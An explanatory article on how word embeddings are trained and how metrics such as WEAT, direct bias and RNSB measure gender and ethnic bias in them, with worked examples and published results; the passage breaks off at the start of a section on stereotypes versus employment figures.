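# Whether tests on word vectors can reveal gender and ethnic bias

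## What are word vectors, and what harm could they carry?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Engineers have used these tables in web search, sentiment analysis and résumé parsing, because they let software treat *physician* and *doctor* as related without a dictionary. The tables also contain unintended associations, including stereotypes about women and men and about ethnic groups. Researchers have designed quick tests that look for such stereotypes in the vectors alone, but they disagree about how informative the scores are.

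Most of this work concerns static embeddings, which have one fixed vector per word, so *club* has the same vector in a sentence about golf as in one about sandwiches. Contextual models such as BERT compute a different vector for a word in each sentence. They have replaced static embeddings in much of the field, but static embeddings are still used. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released new sets, the larger with about 1.29 million words, and recommend them for settings with few resources, models that must run with little computing power, and interpretability work.

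### Learning a word from its neighbours

The methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings tend to appear near similar words. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) traces this idea to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. If it is right, a program can learn something about meaning from unlabeled text by tracking which words appear near each other.

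Word2vec does this by prediction. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) proposed two designs in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The easier one to picture, skip-gram, predicts the words around a given word. In a common version, each word has two vectors, one for when it is in the middle and one for when it is a neighbour. The program takes a pair of words that occur together, computes the dot product of their vectors (multiply them entry by entry, then add up), and adjusts the vectors to raise it. It also draws some random words, five per real pair in the settings that Bojanowski and colleagues used, and adjusts the vectors to lower their dot products with the middle word. Two words that appear near the same words receive similar adjustments, so their vectors converge, as *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes.

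GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) instead starts by counting how often each word occurs near every other word in the whole corpus. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. It gives very rare pairs little weight because their counts are mostly noise.

The third method, fastText, extends skip-gram by using the parts of words. Bojanowski and colleagues cut each word into overlapping pieces of three to six letters, then add up the vectors for these pieces and a vector for the whole word. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of *where*, whose three-letter pieces include *whe*, *her* and *ere*. Special marks at the beginning and end of each word distinguish the *her* inside *where* from the pronoun *her*, which matters for measuring gender. The method can also build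 a vector for a word that never occurred in the training text, which helps with rare words and with languages that have many word endings.

### Angles and differences

To compare two words, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between their vectors, known as cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line is the dot product and the bottom line is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so only direction affects the result. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and they point in almost the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at a right angle and have a cosine of 0. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have more entries. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives *school* and *university*, and *lake* and *river*,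 as examples of words whose vectors lie close together.

Differences between vectors also carry information. Mikolov and colleagues subtract the vector of *man* from that of *king*, add the vector of *woman*, and look for the nearest word by cosine. Leaving out the three original words, the nearest is *queen*. On a standard set of such analogies, Carlson and colleagues got 72% right with new vectors of 300 entries and 46% with vectors of 50.

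Pennington and colleagues explain why subtraction does this with the example of *ice* and *steam*. In their corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*. For *gas* the ratio is 0.085. For *water*, which goes with both, it is 1.36, and for *fashion*, which goes with neither, it is 0.96. The ratio is therefore far from 1 for words that distinguish *ice* from *steam*, and close to 1 for words that go with both or neither. GloVe fits its dot products to logarithms, and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the vector *ice* − *steam* has a large positive dot product with *solid*, a large negative one with *gas*, and one near zero with *fashion*.

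Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, apply the argument to *king* and *queen*. They model a word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and assume that each attribute multiplies the chance of a given context word appearing nearby, independently of the other attributes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so switching a word from masculine to feminine then changes its statistics by the same amount whether or not the word is also royal. The step from *king* to *queen* therefore matches the step from *man* to *woman*. Real words don't fit this model exactly, but the pattern held when the team added noise to the model, and the model's predictions fitted text from Wikipedia.

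Analogies of this kind persist even after researchers delete every co-occurrence of the paired words, *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*, from the training data. The relation comes from the other words that appear around each word. The theory accounts for this finding, which matters a good deal for bias.

### How a stereotype becomes a distance

The definition of *nurse* doesn't specify a gender, but its vector can still acquire a gender association from the corpus. Suppose a corpus mentions nurses mostly in sentences that contain *she* and *her*, and in the kinds of passage where women appear more often than men. Training adjusts the vector of *nurse* to fit those neighbours, and the vector of *woman* to fit many of the same ones. As a result, *nurse* ends up at a smaller angle to *woman* than to *man*. In terms of the attribute model, *nurse* behaves as if it were partly feminine.

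*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that *male nurse* is several times more frequent in text than *female nurse*, because writers tend to leave the expected gender unsaid. A simple count of neighbouring pairs would therefore class *nurse* as a male word, but the embedding studied in the paper places it nearer to the female words because it draws on the wider pattern of contexts. This is a reason to test vectors, since they can reveal an assumption that writers share but rarely state.

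The evidence of bias is the difference between two similarities. *Nurse* is fairly close to *woman* and somewhat close to *man*, since all three words refer to people, and Bolukbasi and colleagues see nothing necessarily biased in that closeness. They treat unequal closeness as the warning sign, but only for words that are gender-neutral by definition. *Brother* refers to a male by definition, so it should be closer to *man*.

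The main example in "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" is a popular word2vec embedding of three million English words and phrases from Google News, much of it written by professional journalists. The same vector arithmetic that completes *man is to king as woman is to* with *queen* also completes *man is to computer programmer as woman is to* with *homemaker*. It cannot distinguish a gender difference that is part of a word's definition from one that is a stereotype.

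Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate how such a distance could cause harm by imagining a search engine that uses an embedding to rank web pages. Someone searches for computer science doctoral students at a particular university. Two students' pages in the university's directory are identical except that one has the name John and the other Mary. The embedding places computing terms nearer to male names, so the engine ranks John's page higher. This example is hypothetical and depends on the ranking formula letting that small difference affect the order, which can't be determined from the vectors alone.

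### Two kinds of harm

Mary could lose something definite, such as a job interview. The person searching could also come away slightly more convinced that computer scientists are men. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach named these two kinds of harm. Crawford presented them to a wide audience that December in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS that Gizmodo covered. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) describes the two terms as dominant in the machine-learning literature from 2017 on.

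Allocative harm comes from distributing resources or opportunities unfairly, as when a lender's software turns down applicants because of their race. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group. It includes showing a group less favourably than others, demeaning it, and failing to recognise that it exists, according to *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020). *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women.

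Representational and allocative harms can occur together or separately. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), spreading a racial stereotype counts as a representational harm even if no loan applicant ever suffers for it. If lenders then discriminate, they cause an allocative harm as well. Allocative harm is easier to observe; a refused loan, for example, is a single transaction with a date and an applicant. Representational harm, according to *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024), affects beliefs and attitudes over a long time and is often a root cause of allocative harm.

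Embeddings fit awkwardly into this scheme. An embedding doesn't by itself deny anyone a loan, and few people outside a laboratory ever look at one. But according to *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), Crawford's talk already applied the idea of representational harm to the way a data set encodes people before anyone trains a model on it, and an embedding is that sort of encoding. Researchers disagree about whether a skewed association in the vectors is itself a harm or only a possible cause of one.

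### Testing the vectors or testing the application

Tests for bias come in two types. An intrinsic metric is a score computed from the vectors alone, while an extrinsic metric is a score computed from the behaviour of an application that uses them.

For an intrinsic test, the tester writes a few lists of words, each standing for a concept. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of *brother*, *father* and *grandfather* for the concept male, and *programmer* and *engineer* for mathematics and science. The test looks up the words' vectors, computes the cosines between vectors from different lists, and reduces them to one number measuring how much closer the science words are to male words than to female words. The best-known such test is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT.

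An extrinsic test needs a working application. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues examine several, including coreference resolution, which means working out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", *she* refers to the farmer. A system with a gender bias will miss that link more often than it would if the pronoun were *he*. The tester runs many such sentences through the system and compares its performance on the stereotypical ones with its performance on the others. The measure is usually precision (the share of the links the system makes that are right) or recall (the share of the links it should make that it does make). Researchers in this field call a gap in either measure "application bias".

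An extrinsic test takes much more work than an intrinsic one. Somebody has to choose a task, train a system on it and obtain test data in which each item is labelled with the group it concerns. Such labels seldom exist. To measure gender bias in hate-speech detection, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to go through a test set of ten thousand tweets by hand and mark each as aimed at men, at women or at neither. An intrinsic test needs only the embedding and the word lists, which already exist for English, and a laptop can do the arithmetic in seconds. It can also be run before anyone has decided what to build. Because one public embedding may end up in many products, a reliable test of the embedding itself would make many later checks unnecessary.

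Unsurprisingly, much of the research on bias in language technology has focused on word vectors. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 54 dealt with embeddings, while 20 dealt with coreference resolution, the most studied application.

### Three questions in one

Whether these tests reveal bias is several questions in one, and the evidence does not support the same answer to all of them.

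One question is whether a score detects an association that is really in the vectors. Researchers can check this without building an application. For *nurse*, they would test whether the tilt towards female words persists with another reasonable choice of words, or is an accident of the word lists or of how often each word occurs in the corpus.

Another question is whether the score predicts what an application does. An engineer who trains a résumé filter on top of the embedding adds new data and a new objective, and the resulting filter may lose, keep or magnify the bias in the vector for *nurse*. To test whether the score is predictive, researchers have to measure both the vectors and the finished system many times and check whether the two sets of scores are correlated. They have often skipped this step. According to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, WEAT began as an indicator, showing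 that word vectors reproduce associations that psychologists had found in human subjects with the Implicit Association Test. Later researchers followed what the same team calls "a somewhat muddy logical journey" to using it as a predictor of bias.

Measurement alone cannot settle whether the association is harmful. A historian who uses an embedding to study how newspapers wrote about nurses wants the vectors to contain the stereotype. In a tool that shortlists applicants, the same vectors might keep somebody from getting a job. Blodgett and colleagues therefore ask anyone who reports "bias" to state which behaviour of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom, and why.

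## How do the tests turn geometry into a bias score?

WEAT is modeled on a psychology experiment but uses cosines instead of reaction times. The main alternatives either measure words along a single direction in the vector space or train a small classifier on the vectors.

### The Implicit Association Test

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the original experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The paper begins with a thought experiment in which a person looks at a series of faces and names, and says "hello" to anything male and "goodbye" to anything female. This is easy. The person then has to say "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. Each half of the new rule is simple, but following both at once makes the person slow down or make mistakes. The slowdown measures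 how strongly the person links male names with male faces and female names with female faces.

The real test runs on a computer with two response keys. In the version about race it has five steps:

1. The subject sorts first names, pressing the left key for names that Americans recognise as Black, such as Latonya, and the right key for names they recognise as White, such as Katie.
2. The subject sorts ordinary words, pressing left for pleasant ones (*lucky*) and right for unpleasant ones (*poison*).
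3. Names and words alternate. Black names and pleasant words now share the left key, and White names and unpleasant words share the right.
4. The subject practises sorting the names with the keys reversed.
5. Names and words alternate again, but this time White names share a key with pleasant words.

The score is the difference in response time between steps 3 and 5. A subject who is faster in step 5 associates pleasant words more strongly with White names than with Black names. Because the score is relative, a subject who dislikes one group can get the same score as a subject who likes both groups but prefers one of them.

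The first experiment used flowers and insects because nearly everybody prefers flowers, and a working test should detect that preference. Thirty-two students sorted words such as *tulip*, *wasp*, *happy* and *rotten*, and responded faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words. In a later experiment, White subjects who described themselves as unprejudiced still responded faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words. Psychologists dispute how well IAT scores predict discrimination. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) pooled 217 research reports in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* and found average correlations with behaviour from 0.02 to 0.37, depending on how the studies were designed.

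### WEAT: cosines for reaction times

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaces the IAT's reaction times with the cosine between two word vectors, where a high cosine corresponds to a fast response. The test represents each of the IAT's four categories as a list of words. Two lists of equal length, X and Y, contain the target words, such as names of flowers and insects. The other two, A and B, contain the attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant terms.

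The paper comes with ten sets of lists, which later researchers call WEAT 1 to WEAT 10. Katô and Miyao (2024) describe several of them in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. WEAT 3, 4 and 5 test European American and African American names against pleasant and unpleasant words. WEAT 6 tests male and female names against career and family words, and WEAT 7 tests mathematics and arts words against male and female words. If a target word is missing from an embedding's vocabulary, Katô and Miyao drop it and a word from the other target list to keep the lists the same length.

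The calculation starts with one target word w and its association with the attributes:

s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (average of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

Suppose A is {*he*, *man*} and B is {*she*, *woman*}, and *nurse* has cosines of 0.22 and 0.26 with the male words and 0.40 and 0.36 with the female words. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.) The averages are 0.24 and 0.38, so s is −0.14. A negative value means the word is closer to the female list.

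The test statistic adds up the associations for each target list and subtracts:

S(X, Y, A, B) = (sum of s(x, A, B) over X) − (sum of s(y, A, B) over Y)

The effect size, d, uses averages in place of sums and divides by the spread:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

Here is a complete test with two words on each side. X is {*engineer*, *programmer*} and Y is {*nurse*, *librarian*}.

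| Target word | List | Association s | Distance from overall mean (−0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| programmer | X | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| nurse | Y | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| librarian | Y | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The average is 0.08 for X and −0.10 for Y, a difference of 0.18. The squares of the four distances in the last column add up to 0.0364. Dividing by three (one less than the number of words) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.110, so d is 0.18 / 0.110, or about 1.63.

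A positive d means that X goes with A and Y goes with B, which is the stereotype in this example, and a negative d means the reverse. The largest possible value is 2, according to *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019). With the sample standard deviation used here, a four-word test can only reach about 1.73, so 1.63 is close to the maximum.

A large d can come from weak associations. If every s in the table were ten times smaller, the difference and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold, and d would still be 1.63. The effect size measures how far apart the two lists are relative to the variation among their words, while the s for *nurse* measures how far that word leans towards the female words.

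### What the p-value is about

A large d could come from a lucky choice of words, so WEAT adds a permutation test. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and recalculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose S is greater than the S of the original lists.

Four words can be divided into a first and a second pair in only six ways. In the example, these give S values of 0.36, 0.12, 0.04, −0.04, −0.12 and −0.36, and the real split has the highest. Taken literally, the definition gives a p-value of zero, because no other split has a higher S. That is misleading with so few splits, so a common correction counts the real split as one of the six. The p-value is then 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the lowest p-value a four-word test can give, however strong the stereotype. With eight words a side,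 there are 12,870 splits and the p-value can fall below 0.0001. With 25 a side, the size of the flower and insect lists in the original IAT experiment, there are about 126 trillion splits, so a program has to draw a random sample of them.

WEAT's result is easy to misread because its formula looks like one from psychology. Psychologists who run an IAT on a sample of students can use a p-value to judge whether the effect would hold for similar people. WEAT's sample consists of words, so a small p-value means that arbitrary regroupings of those words would rarely separate as well as the real lists do. It doesn't show how many people hold the stereotype, or whether an embedding trained on different text would contain it. For the same reason, a d of 1.2 from WEAT is not the same amount of bias as a d of 1.2 from an IAT.

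Like other statistical tests, WEAT can support the hypothesis that an embedding contains a certain stereotype, but as *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out, it cannot prove that the stereotype is absent.

### Scoring one word or one list

WEAT reduces four lists to one number and loses some information. Adding 0.20 to every association in the example puts *engineer* at 0.30, *programmer* at 0.26, *librarian* at 0.14 and *nurse* at 0.06. All four words now lean male, but the gaps between them are the same as before, so d is still 1.63. This means d alone doesn't show whether *nurse* is closer to *woman* or to *man*.

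Caliskan and colleagues also proposed a version that scores words individually, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test or WEFAT. It divides a word's association by the spread of that word's own cosines:

WEFAT(w, A, B) = s(w, A, B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all attribute words x in A and B)

For *nurse*, the four cosines 0.22, 0.26, 0.40 and 0.36 have a standard deviation of 0.084, so the score is −0.14 / 0.084, or about −1.67. This standard deviation is over the attribute words, whereas WEAT's is over the target words.

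The test is called "factual" because the researcher then compares the words' scores with real-world numbers, such as the percentage of workers in each occupation who are women. If the scores closely rise and fall with those numbers, the vectors reflect a fact about the labour market, though the text may also have exaggerated that fact in ways the match does not show.

Later work mostly calls the one-sided test SC-WEAT, for single-category WEAT, and often applies it to a whole list of words. *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics* (2022) uses it alongside ordinary WEAT to recover information lost in the combined score. For example, if WEAT rates musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons, running SC-WEAT on each list can show whether instruments lean towards the pleasant words, weapons lean towards the unpleasant ones, or both.

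### A direction for gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues instead looked for a single line through the vector space from male to female, and measured where other words fall along it.

Subtracting *he* from *she* gives such a line, but any one pair is noisy. *Man* can mean a male person or people in general, and it can also be an exclamation or a verb, as in *man the station*. *Grandfather* is also a verb, used of regulations. The team therefore used ten pairs, including *woman* and *man*, *mother* and *father*, and *Mary* and *John*. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers to list words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as *sewing*. They then tested whether each listed word was closer to the expected member of each pair. *She* and *he* sorted 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones correctly. *Mary*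 and *John* sorted only 75% of the definitional words correctly, perhaps because first names carry a lot of information besides gender.

The ten differences do not point exactly the same way, so the team combined them with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten, and no direction accounted for as much when the team repeated the analysis with random vectors. They call this direction g, the gender direction. With g scaled to length 1 and pointed towards the female side, each word's score is cos(w, g), which is positive for words that lean female and negative for words that lean male.

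To get one number for a whole embedding, the tester lists the words that ought to be neutral in the application at hand. If N is that list, the direct bias is

DirectBias_c = average over all w in N of |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the score is the average size of the lean. With c = 0, every word that leans at all counts as 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest c = 0 for cases such as admissions, where even a slight preference for one candidate because of gender would be unacceptable. But almost no vector is at an exact right angle to g, so an ordinary embedding would score close to the maximum with c = 0.

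Direct bias with c = 1 was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, and the team took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The figure is hard to interpret alone. Two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so 0.08 is less than twice the average expected by chance. An average can also hide a few words with a strong gender component among many with almost none. And because the formula takes absolute values, an embedding in which every occupation leans male can have the same score as one in which half lean male and half lean female.

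### How the two approaches are related

Direct bias and WEAT look unlike each other, but both come down to directions. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a page in the documentation of a software toolkit for fairness audits, works out the connection. Scale every vector to length 1, so that a cosine is just a dot product. The average of a word's dot products with a list of vectors equals its dot product with the average of the list. A word's association can therefore be written as

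s(w, A, B) = w · (average of A − average of B)

The part in brackets is a direction from one attribute list to the other. If A is {*she*} and B is {*he*}, it is the simplest form of the gender direction. Averaging over the target lists in the same way turns the top line of the effect size into

(average of X − average of Y) · (average of A − average of B)

WEAT measures how closely two directions align, such as the one from arts to science and the one from female to male. Direct bias compares individual words with the gender direction alone. If every occupation in an embedding leaned male by the same amount, direct bias would detect the lean, but a WEAT on two lists of occupations would show no difference between them.

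Exchanging targets and attributes can change the effect size and p-value for the same embedding. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made this exchange in WEAT 6, using career and family words as the targets, and Katô and Miyao followed them. The numerator of d stays the same, because a dot product does not depend on the order of its two vectors. The denominator changes, because the standard deviation is now over career and family words instead of names. The p-value can change because the permutation test shuffles a different set of words.

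### Indirect bias

Gender associations can affect the distance between two words even when neither word refers to gender. In the Google News embedding, *receptionist* is much closer to *softball* than to *football*. Receptionists aren't known to play more softball than other people, so the two words are more likely to be close because both are associated with women.

Plenty of similar pairs are innocent, though. *Mathematician* and *geometry* both lean male, but they would be close to each other in any case. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a way to estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, so they split each vector into a part along the gender direction and a remainder:

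w_g = (w · g) g  and  w_⊥ = w − w_g

They then compare the original similarity of two words w and v with the similarity of their remainders, and express the drop as a fraction of the original:

β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w_⊥ · v_⊥) / (‖w_⊥‖ ‖v_⊥‖) ] / (w · v)

For example, two word vectors of length 1 might have a cosine of 0.30 and dot products with g of 0.5 and 0.4. Their gender parts contribute 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the similarity, so the remainders have a dot product of 0.10. The remainders have lengths of about 0.87 and 0.92, and dividing the dot product by both lengths gives a cosine of 0.126. The similarity has fallen from 0.30 to 0.126, so β is 0.174 / 0.30, or 58%.

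To find cases, the team drew a line from *football* to *softball* and looked at the occupations furthest out at each end. At the softball end, β was 67% for *receptionist* and 35% for *waitress*, but −1% for *pitcher*, which is near *softball* because pitchers play the sport. At the other end, it was 31% for *businessman* and 2% for *footballer*. In this example, β separates the words that seem to be there because of gender from those with a natural link to the sport quite well. It is not a true percentage, and it can be negative, as for *pitcher*, because taking out gender can also make two words slightly more similar.

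β depends entirely on g. If some of what an embedding encodes about gender lies outside that one direction, it stays in the remainders, and β treats it as a similarity that has nothing to do with gender.

### Generating analogies

The usual three-word analogy puzzle is a poor way to search for bias, since the tester has to think of *computer programmer* before the embedding can return *homemaker*. Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the puzzle so that it starts from *she* and *he* alone and returns whole pairs of words. They score every pair x and y in the vocabulary:

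score(x, y) = cos(*she* − *he*, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high if the step from y to x points in nearly the same direction as the step from *he* to *she*. The distance condition excludes pairs of words that are barely related. For vectors of length 1, a distance of at most 1 means an angle of at most 60 degrees, and two random words in an embedding of this kind would be much farther apart. The program lists the pairs with the highest scores and uses each x only once to avoid near-duplicates.

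Some of the resulting pairs differ in gender by definition, such as *queen* and *king* or *waitress* and *waiter*. Others reflect stereotypes, such as *sewing* and *carpentry* or *nurse* and *surgeon*. The score does not distinguish the two kinds, so the team had ten crowd workers in the United States judge whether each analogy made sense and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least half of the workers saw a stereotype in 29 of the 150 analogies.

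This makes the method good at finding associations nobody thought to test, but awkward for measuring bias. The count depends on the distance limit, how many pairs the program prints and who rates them. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked the workers about stereotypes in their culture rather than about bias, partly because they expected more consistent answers and partly because people may be more comfortable discussing their culture's prejudices than their own.

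### RNSB: a classifier in place of an angle

The methods described so far compare two poles at a time, such as male and female or European American and African American names. That suits gender as most of these studies treat it, but not nationality or religion, where a tester may want to compare a dozen groups. In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, Sweeney and Najafian also object that an angle between two vectors has no obvious meaning in terms of discrimination. Their alternative, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), feeds the vectors into a small machine-learning model and measures bias from its output.

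The tester takes a published list of positive and negative words, of the kind used for scoring product reviews, and looks up their vectors. The tester then trains a logistic regression on these vectors to predict the probability that a word is negative. This simple classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Geometrically, the weights define a direction from positive to negative sentiment, and training chooses the direction that best separates the two lists.

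Next the tester gives the classifier words it was not trained on, the identity terms, which might be names of nationalities or religions. None of them ought to be more negative than the others. If f(k) is the probability for the term k, and there are t terms, the tester divides each probability by the total so that they add up to 1:

p_i = f(k_i) / (f(k_1) + … + f(k_t))

In the fair case every p_i is 1/t. RNSB is the distance of the actual shares from this even split, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

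RNSB = sum over all terms of p_i × log(p_i / (1/t))

Suppose four terms have negative probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum, 2, gives shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, RNSB is about 0.054. It would be 0 if the shares were equal and about 1.39, the maximum for four terms, if one term had the entire share. On real vectors, national-origin terms had an RNSB of 0.62 in GloVe and 0.01 in ConceptNet, an embedding that mixes in curated sources.

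RNSB is a relative score, so it measures only how much the terms differ in negative sentiment. If the classifier gave all four terms a 0.9 probability of being negative, RNSB would be zero, although an application built on those vectors might treat every nationality as an insult. Sweeney and Najafian also have to assume that the sentiment list is unbiased, since otherwise the score would mix prejudice in the list with prejudice in the vectors. They chose a very simple classifier so that it would add as little bias of its own as possible.

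RNSB uses a trained model to make predictions, so it is closer to an application than WEAT is. It is still an intrinsic metric, because its classifier classifies single words and nobody would use it to sort real reviews.

Later researchers extended RNSB to any target and attribute words, so that it can test, say, occupations against male and female words. Katô and Miyao noticed two problems with this. The extended version pools all the target words, so it makes no difference to the score which target list a word is in. And the divergence is never negative, so it cannot show which way the bias runs. An embedding in which women go with science and men with arts could get the same score as one with the usual stereotype. This matters for anyone testing a method of debiasing, which may overshoot. For two target lists they use a simpler formula:

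( f(T₂) − f(T₁) ) / ( f(T₁) + f(T₂) )

Here f(T) is the average probability that a word in list T belongs with the second attribute list. If the averages are 0.3 for T₁ and 0.6 for T₂, the score is 0.33. Swapping the averages changes the score to −0.33 but leaves the divergence at 0.057.

### What each method needs

Researchers still use these measures, including well outside their original setting. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) applies WEAT and RNSB to the vectors of emojis with different skin tones. It also uses Relative Norm Distance, a simpler score that measures whether a list of neutral words is on average closer to one group of targets than to another. All of these methods need the embedding itself, and the table lists what else the tester has to supply.

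| Method | Input besides the vectors | Bias it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Two target lists and two attribute lists | Whether two concepts differ in their association with two attributes, such as science and arts with male and female |
| WEFAT | Single target words, two attribute lists, and a real-world figure for each word | The lean of each word, and whether the leans follow the real-world figures |
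| SC-WEAT | One target word or list and two attribute lists | The lean of one concept towards either attribute |
| Direct bias | Pairs such as *she* and *he*, and a list of words that should be neutral | The average size of the neutral words' lean along the gender direction, without its sign |
| Indirect bias (β) | The gender direction and two neutral words | How much of the similarity between the two words comes from the gender direction |
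| Generated analogies | One seed pair, a distance limit and human raters | Stereotyped word pairs that nobody listed in advance |
| RNSB | Labelled positive and negative words, and any number of identity terms | Uneven negative sentiment across many groups at once |
| Relative Norm Distance | Two groups of targets and a list of neutral words | Whether the neutral words are on average closer to one group |

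## What have the tests found about gender and ethnicity?

Caliskan and colleagues got the first WEAT results using the largest set of publicly available GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from published psychology experiments. Using existing vectors and word lists left them little room to adjust the test to get the answer they expected. They published the study in *Science* in 2017. An earlier draft, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, describes each test.

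| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Names from a résumé experiment | Pleasant and unpleasant (original list) | 1.50 |
| Names from a résumé experiment | Pleasant and unpleasant (shorter, later list) | 1.28 |
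| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 |
| Maths and arts words | Male and female | 1.06 |
| Science and arts words | Male and female | 1.24 |

The first two rows are controls, as they were for the IAT. The third row uses the names from the original IAT experiment, except for some African American names that were too rare in the web text. The team also dropped the same number of European American names at random to keep the lists the same length. The remaining European American names were closer to words like *love* and *peace*, and the African American names were closer to words like *filth* and *murder*.

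The résumé names come from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the vectors, the same names tend to be closer to the pleasant words. This is suggestive, but the team that tested the vectors assumed the link to hiring. They treated closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an interview invitation, and did not check whether the individual names that got fewer interviews also had the worst scores.

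The career and family result is the most extreme. Its d of 1.81 is close to the maximum and implies that the gap between the average male name and the average female name is more than four times the typical spread among names on the same list. For maths and arts, where d is 1.06, the gap is only about 1.3 times the spread within each list, so the lists overlap a good deal. The two results look more alike than they are because, near the maximum, even a large increase in the gap raises d only slightly.

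Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated all the tests on the word2vec vectors from Google News and again found a large, statistically significant effect in each. They also describe how the result for names could affect a product. If a crude program rated film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is, it would give a review that mentions actors with African American names a lower rating than the same review with European American names.

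### Occupations and first names

The team used WEFAT to check the associations of single words against facts outside the text. They scored how strongly each of 50 occupation names was associated with the female words, then compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Because the vectors only cover single words, they had to shorten some job titles, such as *chemical engineer* to *engineer*.

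The correlation between an occupation's score and women's share of that occupation in the United States was 0.90, so women's share accounts for about 81% of the variation in the scores. The embedding was trained on web pages, not employment records.

The team then did the same with 50 first names that both women and men use, such as Kelly, Jamie and Taylor, and found a correlation of 0.84 with the 1990 census. The somewhat lower correlation may be due to the age of the census data. This case is useful because it has little to do with prejudice. The share of people called Taylor who are women is a fact about naming, and the vectors reflect it through the words that appear around the name.

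These scores don't depend much on the choice of embedding. The gender scores of occupations in GloVe and word2vec had a correlation of 0.88. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who measured occupations along the line from *he* to *she* instead, found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the same two embeddings. Since one embedding was trained on web pages and the other on news articles, the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one algorithm or one collection of text.

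### Employment figures or stereotypes?

An embedding could match the employment figures because writers describe the world as it is, or because they share stereotypes that match the same figures. One way to check is to ask people what the stereotypes are.

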